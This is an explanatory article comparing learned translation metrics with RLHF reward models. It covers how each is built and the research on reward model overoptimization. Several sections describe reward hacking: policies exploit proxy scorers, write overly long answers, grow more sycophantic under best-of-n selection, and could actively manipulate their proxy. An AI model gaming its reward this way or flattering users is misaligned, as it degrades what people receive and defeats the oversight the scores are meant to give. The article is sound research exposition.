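# Learned translation metrics as reward models, and the parallels with overoptimization in RLHF

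## What are learned translation metrics and reward models?

A learned translation metric is a model that predicts how highly a person would rate a translation. Researchers train it on translations that people have rated, then use it to score new ones. The best known is COMET, which the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020. A reward model similarly scores answers from chatbots and other language models, after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions.

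Learned translation metrics and reward models both stand in for human judgment, which is slow and expensive. People use them to measure quality, but also to pick the highest-scoring output or to train a model to produce high-scoring outputs. A score that tracked quality well on ordinary outputs may then track it badly, and can keep rising while quality stalls or drops. Whether translation and RLHF share one problem or have two different ones depends in large part on how each field builds its scorer and uses the score.

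### How people rate translations

Most public ratings come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which recruits people every year to judge the output of competing systems. In its simplest format, direct assessment, a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), WMT's direct assessment scores from 2015 to 2023 cover nearly 50 language pairs and come mostly from non-expert raters. Because some raters are harsher than others, the organizers also publish scores standardized for each rater.

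Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires more work and more expertise. Professional translators highlight each error, label its category (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and rate its severity. Fixed weights then convert these annotations into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version in which a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyze scores 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment (a sentence or short passage), so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

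*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, illustrates both formats with the same translation. The Portuguese source means "the best food in the world is Portuguese", and the system's English is "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." The bare score is 0.7, which doesn't show that the meaning was reversed. The MQM marks do show this, with a major accuracy error at "worst" and a minor fluency error at "are", for a total of 6 points under the weights above.

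The choice of rating format can change which translations rank highest. In 2020, WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last among the nine Chinese-to-English entries they rated. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the same material, that human translation did better than the best machine system, scoring 3.62 against 5.03 (lower is better).

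Newer protocols mix the two formats. In error span annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100. A contrastive version, which WMT first used in 2026, shows raters several translations of one text side by side. Raters still disagree a lot, so any model fitted to their ratings learns from noisy targets. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese output. Two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average when they saw one translation at a time, and by 17 when they saw three. When one translator scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by about 10 points.

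### From ratings to a metric

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, are lexical. They apply a fixed formula to the overlap in words or characters between a system's translation and a reference translation written by a human. A sentence has many good translations, but a correct one scores lower if it uses different words from the reference.

COMET replaces the formula with a neural network. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built it in three stages:

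1. A pretrained multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, converts the source, the system's translation and the reference translation into vectors, that is, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Because the encoder has already learned from text in many languages, sentences in different languages land in one shared space. Averaging over the words leaves one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the translation and *r* for the reference translation.
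2. The network compares the vectors. It multiplies *h* by *s* and by *r*, element by element, takes the absolute differences |*h* − *s*| and |*h* − *r*|, and joins the results to *h* and *r* in one long vector.
3. A small feed-forward network, the regression head, maps that long vector to a single number.

Training fits the network's output to the human rating by minimizing the squared error. If the raters gave a translation 0.80 and the network outputs 0.65, the squared error is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, and training adjusts the weights of the head and the encoder to reduce it. The encoder has already learned much of what the metric needs during pretraining, so a small set of ratings can be enough. One of the original COMET models learned from about 12,000 MQM-rated translations of customer support messages. Rei and colleagues also trained a variant on ranked pairs, so that it places the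 better translation closer to the source and the reference translation than the worse one.

They tested the models on pairs of translations where human raters had preferred one. On English to German, BLEU's rank correlation with the raters was 0.248, and that of the MQM-trained COMET was 0.398. This means that BLEU scored the raters' choice higher in about 62% of pairs and COMET did so in about 70%, so even COMET is far from reliable on any single sentence.

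COMET takes the source sentence as input but relies far more on the reference translation. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) tested this on good German-to-English translations with an average COMET score of 0.89. Replacing the source with an unrelated sentence lowered the score to 0.85, while replacing the reference with an unrelated one lowered it to 0.43.

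A quality estimation (QE) metric scores a translation by comparing it with the source text, without a reference translation. It can therefore score translations of text that no human has translated yet, which is what translation systems usually handle in practice. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) describe a widely used QE metric in *CometKiwi*. They first trained it on 657,000 direct assessments in 24 language pairs, with the reference translations as extra training material, and then adapted it to score from the source and translation only.

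Both kinds of metric can give wrong scores to input unlike anything in their training data. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested them on empty translations, which should score zero. On German to English, CometKiwi gave empty translations an average score of 0.54, compared with 0.79 for a real system's output, and in 8 of 550 cases it scored the empty translation higher than the real one.

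The underlying models have since grown. Google's MetricX-25 puts a regression head on the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3, and the same network works with or without a reference translation. Some teams now prompt a general-purpose language model for a score instead of fitting a model to ratings. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) does this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) uses open models of under 30 billion parameters. The older design remains competitive. In the *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but baseline metrics that use a reference translation beat them on individual segments.

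### From preferences to a reward model

The standard RLHF recipe comes from InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate answers that people wrote to sample prompts. Next, people compare different answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn a higher reward. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

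A reward model looks much like a COMET-style metric inside. It is a language model with an added output that produces one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*. The difference lies in the training data. Nobody tells the model that an answer deserves 73 out of 100; the data hold only verdicts of the form "this one is better than that one". To get from verdicts to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two hidden scores:

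$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives a chance of 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%, that a person prefers the first answer. With a difference of 3 the chance would be 95%, and with equal scores 50%. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Over many thousands of comparisons, this pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down.

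The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas a metric trained on ratings produces scores on the raters' scale.

### How to push a score up

The simplest way to optimize against a scorer is best-of-n, which doesn't change the model. The model produces *n* outputs, and the highest-scoring one is returned. Translation researchers call this reranking, or QE decoding when the scorer is a QE metric.

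Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also samples many translations, but it uses a metric to compare each candidate with all the others, treating them as reference translations. It then chooses the candidate with the highest average score. For example, if A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C of 0.6, and B and C of 0.7, the averages are 0.75 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.65 for C, so B is chosen. The metric can be lexical or learned. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) tested MBR decoding with neural metrics and had nine professional translators evaluate the results using MQM.

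Policy-gradient training changes the model itself. The model samples outputs, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Suppose a system translating the German word *Bank* in a sentence about a park writes "bank" 60% of the time and "bench" 40%. If the scorer gives "bank" 0.4 and "bench" 0.8, the average score is 0.56. "Bench" scores above average, so its probability rises a little, perhaps to 45%, and the cycle repeats. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version that keeps each update small. According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), translation researchers were training systems in this general way by 2016, with lexical metrics as the reward. RLHF appeared in 2017, for game playing and robotics.

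All this selecting and updating moves the distribution of outputs away from that of the starting model. KL divergence measures how far. For each possible output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these values using the new probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the optimized one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If training raises the probability that the system above outputs "bench" from 40% to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55 nats. An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. Best-of-n also has a divergence, which depends on *n*.

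Developers often use KL divergence to limit how far a model moves from its starting point during training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define the RLHF problem as maximizing expected reward while keeping the KL divergence within a limit *K*. A KL penalty is a softer constraint that subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward.

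### Goodhart's law, the proxy-gold gap and overoptimization

The reason for such a constraint is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Translation researchers plan for this. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautioned that its ranking, which relied on automatic metrics, might favor systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding. The official ranking was to be based on human evaluation.

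Describing the problem precisely requires two quantities. The proxy is the score being optimized, such as a COMET score or a reward. The gold is the quality that score is meant to measure, or in practice the best available measurement of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used these terms in the experiments that set the pattern for later work on RLHF.

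Two different things can then go wrong, and it is easy to run them together. The proxy-gold gap is the amount by which the proxy's gain exceeds the gold's gain. Overoptimization is the regime in which the proxy keeps rising while the gold falls. With invented numbers, and both scores on the same scale:

| | After light optimization | After heavy optimization | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A growing gap only | proxy +10, gold +5 | proxy +20, gold +10 | 5, then 10 |
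| Overoptimization | proxy +10, gold +5 | proxy +20, gold +2 | 5, then 18 |

In the first row, the actual improvement is smaller than the score suggests, and the gap widens as optimization continues, but the heavy optimization was still worth doing. In the second row, heavy optimization did harm, and stopping early would have been better. The proxy score alone is not enough to tell the rows apart. Knowing that the gap has widened doesn't help, because it widens in both.

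The first row is what plain noise produces. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the proxy equals the gold plus an independent random error. Choosing outputs for a high proxy then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If the gold and the error both follow normal distributions, the expected gains are related by

$$\text{gold gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

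With equal variances, as in the first row, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, however long optimization continues. The gap between them grows without limit, but the gold score never falls. For it to start falling, the scorer's errors must have a differently shaped distribution or depend on the outputs, so that the very highest-scoring outputs are worse than those scoring slightly lower. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score start to fall in their experiments and concluded that this simple kind of noise could not be the whole explanation.

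## Can a translation metric serve as a reward model?

A translation metric can technically serve as a reward model. Reinforcement learning needs a function that takes an input and an output and returns a number, and the algorithm works the same way wherever that function came from. QE metrics and reward models are both functions of this kind. Gehrmann argues in a position paper that the developers of both face the same choices about data, inputs and outputs, and end up with the same flaws. In this account, the main difference is that a metric usually covers one task, while a reward model has to score many.

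A team applying RLHF to a new task normally has to collect human feedback and train a reward model from scratch. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) point out that translation researchers can skip this work by reusing COMET and similar metrics as reward models. They use COMET and its QE version directly as the reward in PPO.

### Human feedback in translation before RLHF

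Translation researchers were already training systems on human feedback before OpenAI applied RLHF to language models in 2019. Ratings were cheaper to collect than translations, since a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one. But a rating doesn't show where the mistakes are or what a better translation would look like. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a player sees the payout only from the machine they chose.

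Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". They simulated human ratings by treating sentence-level BLEU as the true quality, then rounding it to a few grades, adding random noise, or making it harsher or more lenient. They based the noise on 7,200 WMT sentences that several people had rated. A translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one rater.

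With undistorted feedback, one pass of training raised sentence-level BLEU by 2.8 points from German to English and by 1.1 from Chinese to English. Adding noise comparable to that of human raters cut the gains by about 30%, while rounding the feedback to six or more grades made no difference. These results are encouraging about careless raters but provide little evidence about overoptimization. The simulated errors depended on a translation's wording only through its BLEU score, so there was no systematic error in the feedback for the system to exploit.

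Real ratings were harder to use. Kreutzer and another group of colleagues had tried to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of an e-commerce site gave to translated product titles, but this failed, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) therefore ran a smaller and more careful study in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen university students rated each of 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks on a five-point scale. Fourteen others saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each.

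Agreement between raters was about the same in both groups, at 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the choices, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Correcting for harsh and lenient raters raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. The team then trained one small network to predict the ratings and another, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to predict the choices, and used each network as the reward model for a translation system. The system started at 27.0 BLEU and reached 28.1 with the network trained on ratings and 27.8 with the one trained on choices.

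Kreutzer and colleagues already used most of the later RLHF recipe, with human judgments, a learned reward and policy-gradient training against it. They also kept the system's sampling conservative so that it wouldn't produce translations far outside what the reward network had seen, which is the same reason OpenAI's researchers later gave for their KL penalty. The evidence of improvement is thin, though. The gain was about one BLEU point, and nobody asked people whether the new translations were better. The reward networks were also trained on 90,000 translations scored by BLEU, because 800 human-rated ones were too few.

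Kreutzer and colleagues trained a new network instead of using an existing quality estimation (QE) tool. They explain that nobody had yet used QE scores to train translation systems directly, mostly because QE tools were designed to predict how much editing a translation would need. The best tools also relied on hand-built linguistic features or word-level corrections, which made them awkward to run inside a training loop.

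### The RLHF line, and who cited whom

Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF in 2017 for games and robotics, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended it to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed people four continuations of a passage, asked them to pick the best, and trained a reward model on the choices. The team used comparisons because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent numerical scores. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

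*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) scaled this up to about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

The RLHF researchers knew about the work in translation. Ziegler and colleagues cite both Nguyen and Kreutzer in their introduction, and Stiennon and colleagues cite Nguyen's paper and the e-commerce study. They trace their reward modeling further back, to methods for ranking search results. Nguyen and colleagues don't cite Christiano's paper, which came out the same year. Kreutzer and colleagues do cite it, and they took their Bradley-Terry training from it.

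*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites all three RLHF papers and objects that nobody had evaluated how reliable the preferences were. This is too strong for the summarization work, where Stiennon and colleagues reported that their hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

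The clearer gap in Stiennon and colleagues' paper is in its coverage of learned metrics. They compared their reward model with ROUGE, a lexical metric for summaries, and found that the reward model predicted human preferences better. Their 73 references do not include BLEURT, COMET or BERTScore, a metric that compares texts using a neural network's representations of their words. Gehrmann criticizes them for this, although BLEURT and COMET were also new in 2020.

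Translation researchers now draw on both lines of research. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), for example, cites Nguyen and Kreutzer alongside InstructGPT. To see whether researchers in the wider fields also draw on both, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers on evaluation metrics and up to 300 on reward models for each year from 2021 to 2025. The papers in each field contained about 10,000 citations a year. Gehrmann counted a cited paper as metrics work if its title or abstract contained "metric", and as reward-model work if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy".

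Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total in this count. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to their own field, compared with 15–20% for metrics papers. Reward-model papers also cited newer work. In 2025, the papers they cited were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for metrics papers.

The trend held when Gehrmann repeated the count with 100 or 200 papers a year, but Gehrmann warns that the exact percentages depend on the keywords. The count misses evaluation papers that don't use the word "metric" in the title or abstract, while the keyword "policy" includes many ordinary reinforcement learning papers. Metrics papers also cite one another at a low rate, so their low rate of citing the other field is less striking. The two fields do seem to be separate, but at least the researchers who founded the RLHF line knew about the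 work on metrics.

### Trying each scorer on the other field's test

If translation metrics and reward models do the same job, each should be able to handle the other's benchmarks. RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark for reward models, includes a translation task in which the scorer sees two translations and picks the one that people rated higher. In the task's hard subset, the two human ratings are close. The benchmark's paper reports that models struggled on this subset and calls for "more sophisticated mechanisms", but it didn't test a translation metric.

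CometKiwi, a 2022 model with 550 million parameters, learned from ratings of single translations, so it scores the two translations separately and chooses the one with the higher score. The other two models in the table are OpenAI's GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 32B, an open multilingual model with 32 billion parameters. They had the best results on the hard subset. The figures are percentages of correct choices, and random guessing would get 50.

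| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi wins clearly from English to Chinese and is one point behind Aya from English to German. Its average for translations out of English is 77, the best of the three. It loses in both directions into English, trailing by 17 points or more from Chinese. Its average over all four directions is the lowest, at 68, against about 72 for each of the others.

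Gehrmann stresses the results for translation out of English. These support the modest claim that the benchmark should have included a metric, since a small, old metric can match or beat far larger models on part of their own test. They don't show that metrics are better judges of translation overall. Gehrmann also doesn't give the number of test pairs per direction, so a one-point difference may mean nothing.

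The reverse test used SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries. Gehrmann gave language models the same instructions as the human annotators and asked whether each summary was attributable to its article. The best model's answers correlated at 0.50 with the human ones. A dedicated metric reached 0.59, but it had the considerable advantage of training on judgments from the same collection. Gehrmann leaves open whether language models have caught up with metrics on this task.

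Both experiments compare metrics with general-purpose language models acting as judges. Neither includes a reward model like InstructGPT's, so they provide indirect evidence about such models.

### Metrics built like reward models

A more direct way to test the likeness is to build a translation metric by the reward-model recipe and see whether it gets better. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, did this. They argue that human ratings are too noisy to predict directly and that the order of two translations is a steadier thing to learn. Their metric, also called ReMedy, takes a source, a translation and optionally a reference translation. It learns from pairs of translations of the same sentence, with this loss:

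$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^- - m)}}$$

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the metric's scores for the better and the worse translation, and *m* is the difference between their human ratings. This is ordinary Bradley-Terry training except for *m*, which requires the metric to separate two translations further when people rated them further apart. If *r*⁺ exceeds *r*⁻ by 1 and *m* is 0.4, the loss is 0.44, compared with 0.31 without *m*.

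The plain version's scores drifted up to an average of 17, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix their overall level. Tan and Monz call this reward explosion. They suspect that translation makes it worse, because two translations of a sentence often differ only in a small detail, and the model exaggerates such differences to tell them apart. A penalty on scores above 3 or below −3 brought the average down to 1.3 and raised the average of system-level and segment-level accuracy from 65.9% to 72.9%.

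The fairest comparison between ReMedy and regression uses the same 0.5-billion-parameter encoder for both. COMET-22, which predicts ratings, put pairs of translation systems in the same order as human raters 82.8% of the time, compared with 85.8% for ReMedy. On individual segments, the figures were 54.5% and 55.4%. A 9-billion-parameter ReMedy scored higher on both measures and beat the 13-billion-parameter MetricX-XXL on whole systems, 91.2% to 85.0%. But those two were almost level on segments, at 58.9% and 58.8%, and they start from different language models, so the training method can't explain all of the gain.

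Tan and Monz made ReMedy's training pairs from WMT's existing ratings; nobody chose between two translations. Their result is therefore about how to fit a model to ratings, and it doesn't show whether people should give ratings or preferences.

This may help explain why Kreutzer and colleagues found the opposite, that regression did better than Bradley-Terry. Their preference network learned from just 400 pairs of real choices, which record only which translation was preferred. Both networks were also small and lacked a pretrained encoder. In any case, the differences are modest, 0.3 BLEU in one study and one to three percentage points in the other. The training method doesn't seem to be a deep difference between metrics and reward models.

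*PEAR* (2026) changes the metric's input to the source and two translations, and its network predicts how much better the first translation is than the second without using a reference translation. If people rated the translations 85 and 70, the target is +15, and with the order reversed it is −15. An extra term in the loss penalizes the network when swapping the translations doesn't flip the sign of its prediction. The network fits the size of the difference by regression, so PEAR isn't a Bradley-Terry model, although its training resembles preference learning.

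The PEAR team also used the same data and encoders to train ordinary QE metrics, which process one translation at a time. On WMT24 data, processing two translations together raised accuracy, again averaged over systems and segments, from 68.6 to 69.4 with 560 million parameters and from 69.0 to 69.8 with 3.5 billion. These gains are small, but the smaller PEAR beat the larger single-translation metric.

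A reward must score a single output, but PEAR scores pairs. One solution is to hold one side of the pair constant, which *PEAR* tests for evaluation. The fixed translation was either a human reference or the output of one of six translation systems. PEAR's standing among other metrics hardly changed, even when the fixed output came from a very weak system. In this form PEAR could supply a training reward, although its developers have so far tried it only for evaluation and MBR decoding. They suggest that combining PEAR with other metrics might help against overoptimization, because its scores correlate less with theirs, but they haven't tested this.

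### Shared methods, separate scorers

Gehrmann's position paper argues that the two fields should work together and share methods, but not merge. Translation researchers have spent years studying how to treat ties, how to collect consistent ratings, and whether a metric that ranks whole systems well also ranks single outputs well. Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure how often the model picks the best answer, which can hide badly scaled scores. Metrics researchers, in turn, could learn to drop outdated metrics and benchmarks as quickly as reward-model researchers do.

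Translation metrics and reward models should stay separate. A company's reward model reflects its own policies, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse, whereas a metric is useful only if its scores mean the same thing everywhere. Goodhart's law is the other reason to separate them. If everyone optimized and evaluated systems with the same few scorers, a system could exploit the scorers' flaws without anyone noticing.

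A translation metric can serve as a reward model, but it is then no longer an independent measure of the system trained on it. Tan and Monz took this into account when they used ReMedy to pick better and worse translations for training a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They compared this model with the same model trained on translations picked using XCOMET, another learned metric, and scored both with several metrics. On the WMT22 test set, the ReMedy-trained model scored 1.2 points higher on BLEU and 0.1 higher on XCOMET itself. These results are better evidence than a higher ReMedy score would have been, but no human rated the translations.

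## What happens when an RLHF reward model is optimized too far?

When developers optimize a language model against a reward model, its answers usually get better at first. If they keep going, the reward model's score continues to rise while the answers stop improving and often get worse. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in their summarization work, where heavy optimization produced summaries that the reward model scored highly and people disliked. Using human raters to plot answer quality throughout optimization would be very expensive, because neighboring points on the curve differ only slightly and each one needs many judgments. Comparing models of different sizes also takes many curves. Gao and colleagues later avoided this cost by using a model in place of the human raters.

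### A large reward model in place of people

The gold standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. Unlike human judges, the model always gives the same pair the same label. The team made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10,000 for testing.

They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the remaining comparisons. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, because they had found that a penalty widened the proxy-gold gap.

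One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was about a tornado, and had a much higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score jumps around like this on any single prompt, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

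### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: if a small change to the policy doubles in size, the divergence roughly quadruples. Its square root is closer to an ordinary distance. These formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

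The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the optimization method and the proxy. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the curve then bends down.

Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 for best-of-n. These coefficients are invented, but the number of samples in the table follows from the standard best-of-n formula for KL divergence, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled per prompt | Gold score |
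|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5 and is back at the starting model's level at *d* = 5. In general, the peak is at *d* = *a*/2*b* and its height is *a*²/4*b*. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives *a*/2*b* as the maximum gold score.) Reaching *d* = 5 with best-of-n would require sampling 200 billion answers per prompt, so in practice best-of-n could lose some of its gains in this example, but not all of them. PPO has no such limit. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in the PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

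With invented coefficients of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.7 (7.4 nats) and returns to zero at *d* = 7.4 (about 55 nats). The RL curve always reaches zero at about 2.7 times the *d* of its peak, compared with exactly twice for best-of-n, so it falls more gently. The formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

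A good fit is weaker evidence when the formula was chosen by trial and error. For best-of-n, though, the team settled on the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the new gold scores followed the predicted curve. The proxy's own score rose roughly in proportion to *d* but didn't fit any simple formula well.

### Bigger proxies, more data and bigger policies

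Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As they grew, *b* fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for every proxy and let only *b* vary. A smaller *b* makes the peak later and higher. In the invented RL example, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from *d* = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

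More training data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684. With 8,000 different comparisons, it fell to 0.655. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold might be specific to their setup, because other OpenAI experiments had shown larger models learning from less data. They also found no simple formula for the effect of data size, a gap that Aouad and colleagues have since addressed with a much larger gold model.

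A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This was surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

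### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues explain the curve using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. In one of these, regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise in that score. In the simple case described earlier, the gold score rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy score, and that fraction equals the gold score's share of the total variance.

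Suppose the proxy gains 1.5 for each unit of *d*, and the variance of its errors is half that of the gold. The fraction is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, so noise alone would let the gold gain 1.0 for each unit of *d*. This matches *a* = 1 in the best-of-n example, and the example's other coefficient shows how much noise leaves unexplained:

| *d* | Proxy score | Gold score with noise alone | Gold score from the formula |
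|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 0 |

Noise explains the difference between the two middle columns, where the gap between proxy and gold scores grows but the gold score does not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the shortfall in *a*, relative to the proxy's slope, as a measure of regressional Goodhart. This kind of noise can arise even without careless raters. The labels in their experiment were perfectly consistent, so the errors must have come from what the proxies failed to learn.

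The difference between the last two columns must have another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mostly extremal Goodhart. A proxy learns patterns that hold for the answers in its training data, and optimization pushes the policy toward answers where those patterns no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might score any longer answer higher. Selecting for length then helps until the answers are longer than people want, after which the proxy's score keeps rising while quality drops. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers where short ones would have been better. If this explanation is right, *b* measures how badly the proxy handles unfamiliar answers, which fits with larger proxies having a smaller *b*.

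The classification has two more categories. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that this effect will look much like noise in its curves. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The paper considers its models too weak to do this, and cautions that its formulas might break down with strong enough models.

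A reward model's errors can also do damage when none of the answers are very unusual. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that best-of-n makes a bad trait more common if the trait is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, but 40% of the answers in the top 1% by reward do, and that these are spread evenly through the top 1%. The best of 100 samples comes from that top 1% about 63% of the time, so at least 25% of the selected answers will be flattering. With 1,000 samples, the figure is 40%. Whether the answers get worse overall depends on whether the flattery does more harm than the other improvements do good. Unlike random noise, these errors all favor the same kind of answer, so drawing more samples makes that kind more common.

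### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of them, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The policy then contains an implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

An answer has a high reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the starting model π₀. The setting β controls how far the policy moves from π₀, and smaller values allow a larger KL divergence.

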